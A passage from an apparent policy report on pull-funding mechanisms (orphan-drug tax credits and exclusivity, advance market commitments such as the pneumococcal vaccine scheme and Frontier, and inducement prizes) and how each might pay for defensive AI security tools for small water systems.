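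The cut in the tax credit should have been a good test of that view. BioCentury's *Not so bad* reported that, before the cut took effect, many drug developers and scholars expected little change because the other incentives and the high prices remained. The biotechnology industry and a patients' group, both lobbying to keep the credit, had estimated that a third of orphan drugs would never have appeared without it, a figure that FDAnews' *House Tax Reform Bill Axes Orphan Drug Research Tax Credit* repeated. Yang's (2022) master's thesis, *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction*, compared orphan drugs with others before and after the cut and found that it was associated with fewer orphan candidates in development, but a single thesis is limited evidence for a policy worth billions of dollars a year.

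### Common diseases in rare slices

The Act's main weakness is that companies influence how doctors and regulators define a disease. Parkinson's disease is too common to qualify, but its late stages affect fewer than 200,000 Americans, and the FDA gave orphan status to a drug for those stages alone. Once the FDA approves a drug, doctors may prescribe it for anything. A company can therefore seek approval for a rare subset of a common disease, collect the incentives and sell the drug to everyone with the disease. Critics call this salami slicing or "orphan drug creep", and Yin calls it balkanisation.

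Yin's model shows when it pays. In simplified form, a company should slice a disease if

*F* / 2 > (1 − *λ*) × *P* × (*N* − 200,000)

The left side is the credit, half of the development cost *F*. *N* is the number of patients who could use the drug, and *P* is the revenue from each. *λ* is the share of normal revenue that the company collects from patients outside the approved slice. It is less than 1 because the FDA bars companies from advertising unapproved uses.

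Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug costs $400 million to develop and brings in $2,000 per patient. Seeking approval for only a slice of 200,000 patients earns the company a $200 million tax credit but loses it 30% of the revenue from patients outside the slice. If 300,000 people could use the drug, slicing costs the company $60 million in sales, so it comes out ahead. If two million people could use it, slicing costs more than $1 billion, and the company does better to seek approval for the whole disease.

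The trials fit this pattern. The share of trials that targeted rare slices was highest for diseases somewhat above the threshold and fell steadily for diseases with more than 500,000 patients. When the six growing diseases lost their orphan status, trials for the diseases as a whole fell, and trials for rare slices of them nearly quadrupled. Doctors also prescribed the sliced drugs more than three times as often as other orphan drugs with the same number of approved patients.

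Yin attributes at least a quarter of the trials that the Act induced to balkanisation. In about 10% of all induced trials, companies had relabelled work they would have done anyway. The other 15% were new work on drugs whose markets were too large to deserve a subsidy. These estimates depend heavily on six diseases. Yin also thinks that companies were often honest when they sliced diseases into subgroups, and credits the Act with about as many well-targeted drugs for real subgroups as balkanised ones.

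Some orphan drugs have very high sales. Humira, an arthritis drug with $18.4 billion in sales in 2017, received four orphan approvals after it was on the market. Bagley and colleagues checked whether each approval changed how doctors used it. After the approvals for childhood arthritis and childhood Crohn's disease, spending on those patients hardly moved, which suggests that doctors had learned nothing new. After the approval for hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease, that disease's share of Humira spending rose from about 1% to 3.5% within a year. More than 90% of the drug's sales were still for common diseases. The FDA tightened its rules against splitting common diseases into rare ones in 1992 and again in 2013, but it cannot see what a company expects to sell.

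### High prices and the defenders' reply

In 2015 the median orphan drug cost nearly $100,000 a year in the United States, almost 20 times the median for other drugs. Some orphan drugs were not new. For example, doctors had used amifampridine for decades to treat rare muscle diseases, at about $1,600 a year, but the price rose to $60,000 after a company obtained orphan approval for it in Europe.

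Defenders of the Act think the results justify it. *The Orphan Drug Act at 40* (Saltonstall, Ross and Kim, 2024) calls it one of the most important and successful American laws for encouraging medical innovation. A high price is also easier to accept when the alternative was no drug. Fewer than 5% of the roughly 6,800 rare diseases have a treatment today.

Bagley and colleagues criticize orphan-drug incentives but concede that exclusivity is not the only reason prices are high. Most of these drugs would have patents anyway, and insurers find it hard to refuse a dying patient the only treatment. Only 27% of the orphan drugs they examined faced generic competition, compared with 50% of other drugs, because a market of a thousand patients rarely attracts a second manufacturer. Removing exclusivity in such a market would do little to lower the price, and by the same reasoning, granting it does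 little to encourage development.

### Exclusivity for software

Energy policy has no close counterpart to market exclusivity, so nearly all the evidence on it comes from medicine. A company that invents a better solar panel may get a patent, but no regulator keeps its rivals' panels off the market for seven years. Electric utilities do have local monopolies, but these exist to avoid building two sets of wires and come with regulated prices.

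Orphan-drug exclusivity works by withholding approval from competing drugs. Companies can sell most security software without anyone's approval, so a government generally can't protect developers of defensive AI this way. It could instead limit its own funding to one product, for example by paying for only one intrusion detector for old water controllers during the first seven years.

It is hard to decide which rivals to exclude. The FDA can usually tell whether two pills contain the same active ingredient, but two security tools can do the same job with no code in common, and AI has made the second one cheap to write. A rule that covered only copied code would add almost nothing to copyright, while one that covered every tool that does the job would also exclude better ones. A government could admit any rival that proves itself superior, as the FDA does, but it would have to keep repeating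 the comparison because attackers change their methods.

Broad exclusivity could also make the operators less safe. If thousands of plants depend on one tool, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can use that flaw everywhere, much as the July attackers may have done with networks that shared a contractor. A seller protected for seven years also has less reason to keep improving its tool, even though AI models change every few months.

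Exclusivity is worth little without buyers who can pay. Kalydeco, a drug that targeted about 5% of cystic fibrosis patients, brought its maker $700 million in 2016 because insurers and governments paid for it. If all 40,000 small water systems in the United States paid $2,000 a year for a detector, the total would be $80 million a year. These systems have no insurer to cover the bill, so a monopolist who raised the price would mostly lose customers.

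A narrower protection makes more sense. Testing is the expensive part of a tool for operational technology, and a rival could avoid much of that cost by citing the first company's results. The government could refuse to accept those results as evidence for anyone else's product for about three years. A rival could still enter by running its own tests or paying a share of the cost of the original ones. The government should publish the results, since operators and security researchers need to see them.

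### A credit, a faster queue and a tradable privilege

A tax credit carries over more easily, because it needs neither a monopoly nor a regulator. The intrusion detector in the earlier example had an expected return of $3 million and cost $6 million to develop, half of it for testing. A 50% credit on testing would lower the cost to $4.5 million, and the company still wouldn't build it. With AI-assisted coding the cost was $3.3 million, and a 25% credit on testing would lower it to $2.55 million, which is less than the expected return, so the company would build it.

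Many security start-ups owe no tax, however. Companies can carry unused orphan credit forward, but at 10% interest a dollar of credit used five years later is worth only 62 cents today. A cash refund would avoid that loss.

The credit would also need a clear boundary, because a company could describe almost any software testing as work on water security. A clinical trial is easy to identify because a company needs permission to run one. The government could limit the credit to tests at approved laboratories or at small plants that agree to host a trial. It should cap the total as well, given how fast the Treasury expected the orphan credit to grow.

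Faster accreditation is the nearest equivalent to the FDA's advice and fee waivers. Some buyers, such as federal agencies, require a security review before using a product, and a government could review tools for small operators first and for free. This would be cheap and worth doing, but it would not persuade many companies to enter the market. Saving the detector's developer a full year would add only about $0.3 million to its expected return.

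The voucher avoids this problem by tying the reward to a richer market. For the developer, or a company that buys the voucher, a year's head start on a product with an expected return of $300 million is worth about $27 million. A developer with an even chance of earning such a voucher would value that chance at roughly $14 million, more than twice the cost of building the detector. The government would pay nothing directly.

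A voucher scheme would need a queue that wealthy companies want to jump. Federal accreditation of cloud services is one candidate, and faster siting of data centres, discussed in a later section, is another. Other applicants might wait longer while reviewers handle the favoured product, and each additional voucher would lower the price of the rest. The voucher must also speed up the review without making it less strict. Orphan drugs show the danger of easier standards. The FDA has approved some after very small trials, including one with 12 patients, and safety problems have been more common among orphan drugs than among other drugs.

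A drug company gets its voucher on approval, even if few patients ever receive the drug. A voucher for defensive AI could come later, say once 500 small operators have used the tool for two years. That would reward uptake, but the developer would need other funding until then.

### Who should qualify

A government that copied the Orphan Drug Act directly would offer a credit for testing qualifying products, perhaps defined as any tool "for water systems serving 3,300 people or fewer". A company that already sells network monitoring to factories could then label its next release as a tool for small water systems, claim the credit for testing it, and sell the same code to everyone.

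Slicing would be a worse problem here than in medicine. Companies cannot advertise a drug for unapproved uses, and the lost sales discourage them from slicing the most common diseases. A software company could label a product for small water utilities and still advertise it to car factories. In Yin's formula, *λ* would then equal 1 and the right side would be zero, so relabelling would be profitable for a product of any size.

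It would be safer to define the qualifying customer and pay for each one served. A vendor could then relabel its product but would earn nothing extra from selling it to a factory. Regulators already know how many people each water system serves, while the FDA lacks comparable counts for many rare diseases. The main loophole is that a large company that owns 200 small systems could claim for each of them, so the rule should count the people served by all systems with the same owner.

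A limit on the operator's revenue would measure need more closely than a limit on population. At the water charges assumed earlier, a system serving 3,300 people takes in about $800,000 a year. A resort town with 2,000 residents and several large hotels might take in much more and be able to buy its own protection. But a town can change its reported water revenue by shifting charges to or from other accounts, and its population is harder to misreport. Population is probably the better main rule, with revenue as a check on unusual cases. Either limit needs a review date, since the 200,000-patient threshold for orphan drugs has gone more than 40 years without one.

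A company needs a development credit before it has any customers, so paying per customer does not settle who should get one. Japan's repayment rule is the best model for deciding this because it requires no sales forecast. For example, a company might receive $2 million and have to repay 10% of what it earns each year from the tool outside the qualifying group. If it sells $4 million a year to large utilities, it repays $400,000 a year and finishes in five years. If only small towns buy the tool, it repays nothing.

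A company could try to avoid repayment by bundling the detector free with products it charges for. Auditors could assign the detector a share of the bundle's price, although the company would dispute the share. Yin warns more generally that a charge on wider sales discourages companies from looking for new uses. A funder would want a water tool to protect rural hospitals too, so sales to other small operators should be exempt. Repayment should also end once the company has returned the original $2 million.

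## Advance market commitments

An advance market commitment (AMC) pays a company nothing until somebody buys its product. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed it in 2004 as a way to get vaccines for malaria and other diseases that mainly affect poor countries. Before anyone has invented the vaccine, donors promise to add money to each early purchase. A company that takes the money agrees to keep its price low afterwards. The promise must come first because a company that invests without one is in a weak position when it later bargains.

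### The hold-up problem

Before a company builds a factory, it can refuse to go ahead unless buyers offer a good price. Once it has spent the money, selling at any price above the cost of making one more dose is better than not selling, so a large buyer can push the price down. A company that expects this invests too little or not at all.

The company developing the intrusion detector from the earlier examples would face the same risk if one agency bought it for every utility. If the agency waited until the detector existed and then bargained the price down from $2,000 to $1,600, the company would lose half its yearly margin of $800 per utility, and its expected return on development would fall from $3 million to $1.5 million.

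Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, put the problem into a formal model. A donor buys vaccine for a poor country from a single company, and the two bargain after the company has built its factory. Each dose costs *c* to produce and *κ* in factory capacity, and the company ends up with a share *β* of the gains from the deal. If the donor owned the factory, it would add capacity until one more dose was worth only *c* + *κ* to it. A separate company stops sooner, when one more dose is worth

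*c* + *κ* / *β*

because it pays the whole cost of capacity and keeps only part of the gain. Suppose a dose costs $2 to produce and $1 in capacity. A company that keeps half the gains builds as though the dose cost $4 instead of $3, and one that keeps a quarter builds as though it cost $6. A company with all the bargaining power has no hold-up problem.

### The terms of the contract

An AMC settles the payment before the company invests. Donors write a technical specification, so that companies know which products qualify, and put a fixed sum into a fund that the donors cannot use for anything else. If they could spend the money elsewhere, they would count each subsidy as a cost when bargaining, and in the model the promise would then give the company no reason to invest.

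The fund pays the company a subsidy on each unit sold until the money runs out. In exchange, the company agrees to cap its price close to production cost, even after the subsidy ends. Buyers pay a small part of the price, known as a co-payment, and if they buy nothing, the company gets no subsidy.

The price cap is the main difference from orphan-drug exclusivity. Under an AMC, donors fund the reward and the price to the buyer stays low.

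### How a company could collect the fund with a small factory

The original design had a flaw that shows up when a single company supplies the product. If it sells *q* doses a year with a subsidy of *s* on each, and the unspent money earns interest at rate *r*, a fund of size *F* lasts *T* years, where

*F* = (*s* × *q* / *r*) × (1 − e^(−*rT*))

With a $1.5 billion fund, a subsidy of $3.50 a dose and 5% interest, a company that makes 200 million doses a year empties the fund in about 2.3 years. A company with a quarter of that capacity takes about 11 years, but the unspent money earns interest, so its payments are worth the same $1.5 billion in today's money. Building the larger factory therefore doesn't increase the value of the subsidy, and in the model, an AMC of this kind adds nothing to a monopolist's capacity.

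As a remedy, economists advising on the first AMC recommended limiting each company's share of the fund to the share of the target supply it promises to deliver. A company that promises a quarter of the doses can collect only a quarter of the money, however long it waits. In the model, this has the same effect as lowering the cost of each dose by *rF* divided by the target. With the figures above, that is 37.5 cents a dose for as long as the factory runs. A contract that paid only if the company delivered the whole target would work even better.

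*Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011) simulated a single manufacturer on roughly the terms of the first AMC. The manufacturer supplied 200 million doses a year with the limit on its share and 55 million without it. Without the limit, two manufacturers supplied 187 million doses between them and three supplied all 200 million. In the formal model of 2020, by contrast, a fund without the limit adds no capacity however many companies take part. The limit raises supply in both models, so a funder who adopts it does not have to decide which is right about competition.

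### Near and distant products

The unlimited fund makes more sense for a product that nobody has invented yet, the case Kremer and Glennerster had in mind. A company deciding whether to start research cares whether the total reward covers the cost, and how fast the fund pays out hardly matters. The fund must be larger than the gap it is meant to close, however, because the donor recovers part of the subsidy when the two sides bargain over price. If research costs $600 million, ordinary sales would bring a profit of $400 million, and the company keeps half the gains from bargaining, the fund must hold $400 million to close the $200 million gap.

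A distant product is also harder to specify. When a vaccine is already in late trials, donors can base the specification on the results. Ten years earlier, they cannot foresee everything that might make a vaccine useless, so a company might develop one that meets the specification but helps nobody. The co-payment guards against this, because a country that sees no value in the product will not pay even a small amount for it. Kremer and colleagues call this a "kill switch". They give it to the country rather than the donor because the donor and the company could agree to trade the useless product and share the money locked in the fund.

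Kremer and colleagues show that a product far from completion can sometimes be cheaper for donors to support than a nearly finished one, even though donors must also pay for the research. A company with a nearly finished vaccine knows its production costs better than donors do, so donors have to offer enough to cover the highest plausible cost and will often overpay. Before the research starts, the company doesn't know the costs either.

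### The pneumococcal vaccine

The first AMC was for pneumococcal vaccines that were already late in development. Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes severe pneumonia, and in 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. A vaccine against the strains common in rich countries already existed, and vaccines that also covered the strains common in poor countries were in late-stage trials.

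In 2007 Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, launched the scheme in 2009 with a target of 200 million doses a year. Companies had to sign ten-year supply contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose. Each could collect a share of the fund equal to the share of the target it promised to supply. In March 2010 GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, so each could earn $225 million.

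Each company received $7 a dose at first, $3.50 from the fund and $3.50 from Gavi and the countries. At that rate, $225 million from the fund covers about 64 million doses, a little over two years of supply. For the other eight years, the company had to sell at $3.50 or less. The poorest countries paid 20 cents of that and Gavi paid the rest.

The $1.5 billion was therefore the smaller part of the bill. If companies had supplied the full 200 million doses a year for ten years, Gavi would have spent about $6.3 billion on its share of the capped price, according to Snyder and colleagues.

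*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that by 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries, which were receiving more than 160 million doses a year, enough for over 50 million children. By 2018 nearly half the children in the eligible countries had received a full course, a higher share than in the rest of the world. India, by far the largest eligible country, did not start until 2017 and then vaccinated in only five states.

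Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives, but some of those children would have received it without an AMC. They acknowledge that they have no valid counterfactual. Without the AMC, the vaccine might have come later or cost more, or donors might have paid for more of the research directly, and nobody knows how much difference the AMC made. They argue that the AMC was worthwhile if there was even a small chance that it sped up the vaccine's arrival, because the vaccine cost only $83 for each year of healthy life it saved.

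The best comparison found for the pneumococcal vaccine, which had an AMC, was the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in children. Gavi paid for the rotavirus vaccine over a similar period without an AMC. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine, and shortages were less severe. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer children would have received it.

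Some of the five-year gap has other causes. Snyder and colleagues noted that a shift in funding priorities and early safety concerns had slowed the rotavirus vaccine. The comparison also starts when each vaccine came on the market, so it cannot show whether the AMC brought the pneumococcal vaccine to market any earlier.

Another possible comparison is the earlier pneumococcal vaccine, which took nine years to get from rich countries to the first Gavi-eligible country, while its successors had almost no delay. But donors started other programmes for the same purpose around the same time, and Snyder and colleagues could not tell whether the AMC or simply the amount of money made the difference. The case is good evidence that a large, firm promise to buy can get a vaccine to poor countries quickly, but weak evidence that an AMC beats an ordinary purchase of the same size. The reviews also come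 partly from insiders, since Kremer, Levin, Snyder and Berndt all sat on the expert group that advised on the scheme's design.

### Did donors pay too much?

Activists objected that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Other critics said that costs had turned out much lower than the donors assumed, so the scheme overpaid drug companies. Kremer and colleagues answer that the relevant figure is the lowest price a company would accept. This price may exceed the manufacturing cost, because the company also has to pay for the factory and may fear that richer countries will demand the same low price.

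They add that offering too little was the more dangerous mistake, because the companies might have refused and children would have gone without. They calculate that if donors could otherwise have saved a year of healthy life for $500, offering $2 would have been better than the actual price only if the chance of refusal was below about 5%. If donors could have saved a year for $150, they could have accepted a 25% chance of refusal. The strength of this reply therefore depends on what else donors could have done with the money.

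Later events partly support the critics. The price fell by 60 cents to $2.90 and both companies stayed, and Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of them would probably have accepted less at the start. On 160 million doses a year, 60 cents a dose comes to $96 million a year. In 2019 a third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, qualified with a vaccine reportedly priced at $2 a dose. Even so, $2.90 was far below the $12 or more a dose that lower-income countries in the Americas were paying, and the $137 that the main US public buyer was paying.

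Critics also object that the companies had already done most of the research, so the donors were rewarding work that would have happened anyway. Supporters reply that the scheme was meant to get companies to build factories big enough to supply poor countries, which nobody else was paying them to do. GlaxoSmithKline opened a $411 million plant in Singapore that could make 300 million doses a year. The plant opened after donors had announced the fund but before the company signed its supply contract, so it is unclear whether the scheme prompted the investment.

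Donors also wanted an early success to show that the idea could work. Kremer and colleagues think a more distant target might have done more good overall. They say governments tend not to choose one because companies with nearly finished products have more reason to lobby and politicians like results that arrive while they are still in office. The same pressures would apply to defensive AI, favoring established security companies with products ready over a start-up with only a design for old water controllers.

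### Covid-19 vaccines

In 2020 Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, used contracts that resembled AMCs. The government promised Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses, roughly $20 each, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine. It also had an option to buy millions more. Kremer and colleagues liken this to the contract that performs best in their model, under which the company must deliver a set quantity to be paid. The government signed when Pfizer still had much of its investment to make.

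Warp Speed combined this pull funding with substantial push funding. The government helped pay for trials and factories at Moderna and other companies before anyone knew whether their vaccines would work. Pfizer took no US government money for development, although its partner BioNTech had German government support. Covid-19 vaccines also had rich buyers worldwide, so we cannot tell from Warp Speed what a purchase contract would do where the customers are poor. In *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim studied both Gavi's scheme and Warp Speed and concluded that AMCs hold strong promise but need other kinds of funding alongside them.

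### Frontier and carbon removal

The largest test of advance market commitments outside medicine comes from climate policy. In 2022 a group of companies formed Frontier, which promised to buy $1 billion of carbon removal by 2030. Carbon removal means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it permanently, for example by spreading crushed rock on fields. At the time, few customers wanted to pay for it, and only a dozen or so companies were trying to do it.

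Frontier buys mainly through offtake agreements, which are contracts to buy future output at an agreed price if and when the supplier delivers it. It spends a smaller part on purchases in advance. The tally in Frontier's *Progress*, as of October 2026, was:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Money contracted | $679 million |
| Carbon dioxide contracted | 1,835,427 tons |
| Carbon dioxide delivered | 91,837 tons |

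Contract prices average about $370 a ton. Suppliers have delivered 5% of what they promised, about 70% of it in the latest year. Frontier warns that some of the rest will probably be late or may never arrive. Suppliers expected to remove more than 50,000 tons in 2026, twice as much as the year before, and they would have to keep doubling that amount every year until about 2031 to meet the existing contracts. They may have the capacity, because in 2025 they broke ground on plants able to remove another 1.4 million tons a year.

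Offtake agreements pay on delivery, so a supplier that fails costs Frontier little money, but it uses up time, and undelivered tons do nothing for the climate. The industry's growth is more encouraging. Frontier counts hundreds of companies today, and more than 350 other corporate buyers that have bought almost four million tons since 2022. These figures are Frontier's own and do not show how many of those companies and buyers would have appeared without it.

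In June 2026 Stripe, Google, Anthropic and other companies added $915 million to Frontier, bringing its total to $1.8 billion. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) describes 10 to 15 larger contracts of eight to ten years and calls later demand the major open question. Carbon removal on the scale Frontier hopes for would need hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2050, which only governments can provide or require. Frontier will therefore favour projects in places where public policy seems likely to pay for removal by the time its contracts end.

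Gavi expected from the beginning to go on buying vaccines after the subsidy ran out. A commitment for small water systems would be closer to Frontier's position, because each town would still have to pay for monitoring every year after the fund was empty.

### Britain's purchase of AI chips

The British government has already used an AMC for AI hardware. In November 2025 it offered to act as "first customer" for British chip companies, spending up to £100 million on AI chips for public supercomputers once the chips reached a set level of performance, subject to due diligence (UK Government, 2025). In June 2026 it raised the sum to £150 million, limited the purchase to new kinds of chip for running trained AI models, and promised to award the contracts that summer (UK Government, *UK AI Hardware Plan*, 2026).

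The awards came in December, 13 months after the first announcement. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) lists the winners as Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, which share contracts worth £146.8 million. Lumai's processors calculate with light instead of electrons. It is too early to know how well the chips will perform or whether other customers will buy them.

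Like an AMC, this commitment combines an advance promise with a performance test, but the government is buying for its own use. No outside buyer has to make a co-payment, so nobody else judges whether the chips are worth having. New chip companies also struggle mainly to win a first customer away from large, established suppliers, which is a different problem from hold-up. The state's venture fund has invested in two of the three winners, so the scheme won't show what a purchase promise achieves by itself.

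A separate UK Government scheme, the *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, includes stronger cyber and national security among its aims. It buys research and development, so it is closer to push funding than to an AMC.

### What the unit would be for defensive AI

Advance market commitments for vaccines pay per dose. The easiest unit to count for software is a licence, but a town can accept a licence and never install the program. Paying for each alert or flaw found would encourage suppliers to inflate the count. The closest equivalent to a dose is one plant protected for one year. To reward uptake, a funder could pay part of the subsidy at installation and the rest twelve months later if the tool still worked and the staff still used it. A later section discusses how to check this.

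Infrastructure sites differ from one another more than children receiving a vaccine do. A rural hospital has hundreds of connected devices and a village well may have one controller, so a flat payment per site would lead every company to serve wells. A payment for each device would reward companies for counting as many devices as possible. Setting payments by a few size bands in each sector would be less precise but harder to exploit.

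The share rule remains useful even though software costs almost nothing to copy, because companies still need people to install the tool and answer the telephone, and those people are scarce. Suppose a fund aims to protect 2,000 plants and pays a subsidy for each year a plant is protected. Without the rule, a company could sign up the 500 easiest plants, perhaps the ones nearest its office, and draw on the fund for decades. The rule would limit that company to a quarter of the money.

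An expiry date would have some of the same effect, because a company that serves few plants would run out of time before it had collected much. The model supports this, since companies in it build more when the value of the unspent fund shrinks over time.

Hold-up may be a smaller problem here than it was for vaccines. Forty thousand water systems that buy separately have little power to force a price down, and a company's main problem is that they can't pay much. Hold-up becomes a problem when a state or national association buys for all of them. Pooling would cut the cost of selling, which is a strong reason to do it, but a pooled buyer should agree on the price before companies start work.

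### Who would co-pay

The operator is the obvious candidate to pay for the service, and Gavi's sliding scale is a sensible model. The poorest countries paid 20 cents a dose, while countries that had become too rich for Gavi's help paid more each year until they covered the full $3.50. A town could start with a token fee that rose with its water revenue. The smallest systems' fees would never cover the cost of monitoring, so a state or federal programme would have to pay the rest for as long as the service ran.

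The co-payment would be a weaker test of quality than it was for vaccines. Countries could rely on published trial results, but a water operator cannot tell a good intrusion detector from a useless one (see the earlier discussion of security markets). An operator can tell whether a tool interrupts work or takes too much time, so the fee would help screen out products that are too burdensome to use. An independent test would have to screen out those that don't work.

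Even a small fee can put buyers off. Kremer and colleagues calculated that an increase of less than 5% in the number of vaccinated children would have been enough to justify dropping the 20-cent charge, even under the assumption least favourable to free vaccines. They suggest treating a new vaccine as a free sample. A free first year might also suit small towns, particularly those that see no reason anyone would attack them. The town would still contribute its operator's scarce time for the installation.

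Companies would also worry that few towns would sign up. When Snyder and colleagues simulated an even chance that countries would want all 200 million doses or none, the manufacturer refused to take part under the share rule. Modest guarantees solved the problem. In the real scheme, UNICEF, the UN children's agency, promised to buy at least 20% of each company's committed supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third, regardless of how much countries ordered. Snyder and colleagues argue that the risk should fall on whoever can do most about it. For small water systems, that is probably the state agencies and rural associations that operators already trust, along with the funder behind them, rather than an unfamiliar software company.

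### How long a promise can last

Gavi's suppliers signed ten-year contracts, and the vaccine children needed stayed much the same over that time. But a defensive AI tool may be out of date within months, and the UK's chip commitment took more than a year just to get from announcement to contract.

The promise must also last long enough for the company to recover its development spending. In the detector example, with a subsidy of $1,000 a year for each utility, the company makes $3.6 million a year over the cost of serving 2,000 utilities. Assuming an even chance of success, 10% interest and no sales after the promise ends, the promise must last a little over four years to cover $6 million of development, or a little over two years if AI-assisted coding cuts development to $3.3 million. Software that is cheaper to develop may become outdated sooner, but it also needs a shorter promise.

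A funder could commit money for five years, for example, while an expert panel updates the required tests every year. The tests should describe results, such as detecting a changed password on a controller within an hour, and leave the choice of AI model to the company.

Updating the tests brings back the hold-up problem. A panel that can tighten them can also refuse to pay a company that has already invested, and Kremer and colleagues warn that an overly strict reading of a specification undermines the whole commitment. Companies would need protection from sudden changes. For example, a product that passed one year's tests could keep its subsidy for 18 months, unless someone found a flaw that endangered plants.

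The funder should also keep some money back. Gavi committed only 30% of its fund in 2010, and the Serum Institute's cheaper vaccine arrived nine years later, in time to compete for the last $262 million. In AI, a better product might arrive within a year. A reserve reduces the first company's reward, which can discourage research on a product that does not exist yet. That effect matters less for tools that only need adapting to old controllers. A reserve would also leave small operators with two or three different products, so a flaw in one would not expose them all.

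## Prizes

Whereas an advance market commitment pays a company each time an operator buys its product, an inducement prize pays for a result, so the winner can collect the money before it has any customers. This makes prizes useful where buyers are too few or too poor to support a product, but the award doesn't require anyone to use what the winner has built.

### The target, the judges and the purse

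The funder has to set a target, a judging rule and a purse before anyone starts work. The target is what an entry must do, for example detect a changed setting on an old water controller within an hour. The judging rule covers who tests the entries, how they test them, and what happens if two pass. The purse has to be large enough to justify the work, but not much larger.

As with other pull funding, companies that fail bear their own costs. The funder therefore doesn't have to guess which team is best, and a group that would never have received a grant can win.

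Each extra entrant makes success more likely but lowers every entrant's chance of winning. If *n* companies each have the same chance *q* of success, and one of those that succeed wins, any one company's chance of winning is

(1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*) / *n*

The top line is the chance that at least one company succeeds, and the companies share that chance equally. The intrusion detector from the earlier examples costs $6 million to develop, has an even chance of success, and brings a successful company $6 million from sales. If the winner also takes all the sales, the figures are:

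| Entrants | Chance of at least one success | Purse at which each entrant breaks even | Expected cost to the funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $6.0m | $3.0m |
| 2 | 75% | $10.0m | $7.5m |
| 3 | 88% | $14.6m | $12.8m |
| 5 | 97% | $25.0m | $24.2m |

A $7 million prize is large enough to attract one company but not two. With five entrants, someone will almost certainly build a detector, but the expected cost is about eight times as high as with one. Paying for five attempts makes sense if nobody knows which approach will work, but is mostly wasteful if all five would build the same thing.

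Contestants often spend more than their chance of winning justifies. The 26 teams that competed for the $10 million Ansari X Prize, for private spaceflight, reportedly spent over $100 million in total. Some teams want the publicity, and others overestimate their chances. A funder can benefit from the extra spending, but a small security company that loses several million dollars may not enter a second contest.

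### Dividing the money

Awarding a prize to a single winner gives entrants the strongest incentive but also leads to the most duplicated effort. Paying second and third place as well makes entry less risky and leaves the funder with several working products instead of one.

Staged awards pay teams for intermediate results and eliminate some teams at each stage. Teams with little capital can use the first payment to finance the next step. The early payments are close to push funding, because the funder loses that money if the final product fails.

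A bug bounty pays outside researchers for each verified flaw they report. It has no overall winner, and the funder can keep it open for years. The funder needs rules for what counts as a flaw and how serious it is, but not a specification for a new product. The bounty pays only for finding flaws, so somebody still has to write and install the fixes.

### Ploughs, cars and 18 modern contests

The best historical evidence comes from the farm machinery competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held from 1839 to 1939. The society announced in advance which kinds of machine it would judge. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), the economists Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas found that prizes drew many more entries and were associated with better patents in the same categories at around the same time.

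For part of the period, the society rotated the prize categories on a fixed schedule, whether or not a field was fashionable. The effect was especially clear in those years, which suggests that the society was not simply choosing technologies that were already advancing. The gain also did not come only from inventors moving over from other kinds of machine.

Medals mattered more than prize money, plausibly because farmers could not easily judge a new reaper and could use the medals to decide which one to buy. Water operators have the same difficulty with security tools, so a credible public award might help a good company sell its product even if the prize money were modest.

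*Innovation Prizes in Practice and Theory* (2016), by Michael Burstein and Fiona Murray, examines the Progressive Automotive X Prize, which offered $10 million for cars that could travel 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. Burstein and Murray found that the organisers had to do much more than name a target and wait, as funders do in economic models, because nobody knew at the outset how to define or test a practical, efficient car. Much of the organisers' work was writing the rules and revising them with help from experts and contestants. Burstein and Murray argue that a prize can solve a well-chosen problem effectively, but that it would be hard to give hundreds of problems this much attention.

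The organisers wanted cars that people could buy, and they required teams to show a plan for making 10,000 a year. The judges could check the plans but not whether customers would buy the cars. Three cars shared the money in 2010, and none went into mass production.

The record looks more encouraging in a broader tally of 18 inducement prizes in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024). Sponsors had awarded 12, after a median of three years. Three were still running, two had ended without a winner and one had made a partial award. Cuéllar and colleagues took this as a sign that prizes have a high success rate, and want to offer prizes of $1 million or more for goals in AI.

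The list is weak evidence for that view. It consists of well-known contests, and 15 of the 18 came from the XPRIZE Foundation. It also treats every award as a success, regardless of what happened afterwards. In 2009 Netflix paid $1 million for a better way to predict which films its customers would like, but it never used the full winning method because the gain in accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

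In 2006 the X Prize Foundation offered $10 million for fast, cheap and accurate sequencing of human genomes. It cancelled the contest in 2013, with no winner, because companies were cutting the cost quickly without it. AI models have improved faster than sequencing did, so ordinary products could easily reach the target of a three-year prize for defensive AI before anyone wins it.

### What people bought after the award

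In 2014 the British foundation Nesta offered the £8 million Longitude Prize on antimicrobial resistance for a quick, cheap test that would help doctors decide whether a patient needed an antibiotic, and which one. Nesta had planned to run the contest for five years, but it took ten. In June 2024 the judges chose a test for urinary infections from the Swedish company Sysmex Astrego. The test can show within 15 minutes whether a patient has a bacterial infection, and in about another half hour which antibiotics would work.

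Sysmex had already begun selling the test in Europe, so the prize led to a product, or at least rewarded one. Getting clinics to use it is harder. Common antibiotics are cheap, and a doctor who prescribes one without testing saves time. Testing mostly benefits future patients, who will need antibiotics that still work. Small water systems have a similar problem when an attack would partly harm people elsewhere.

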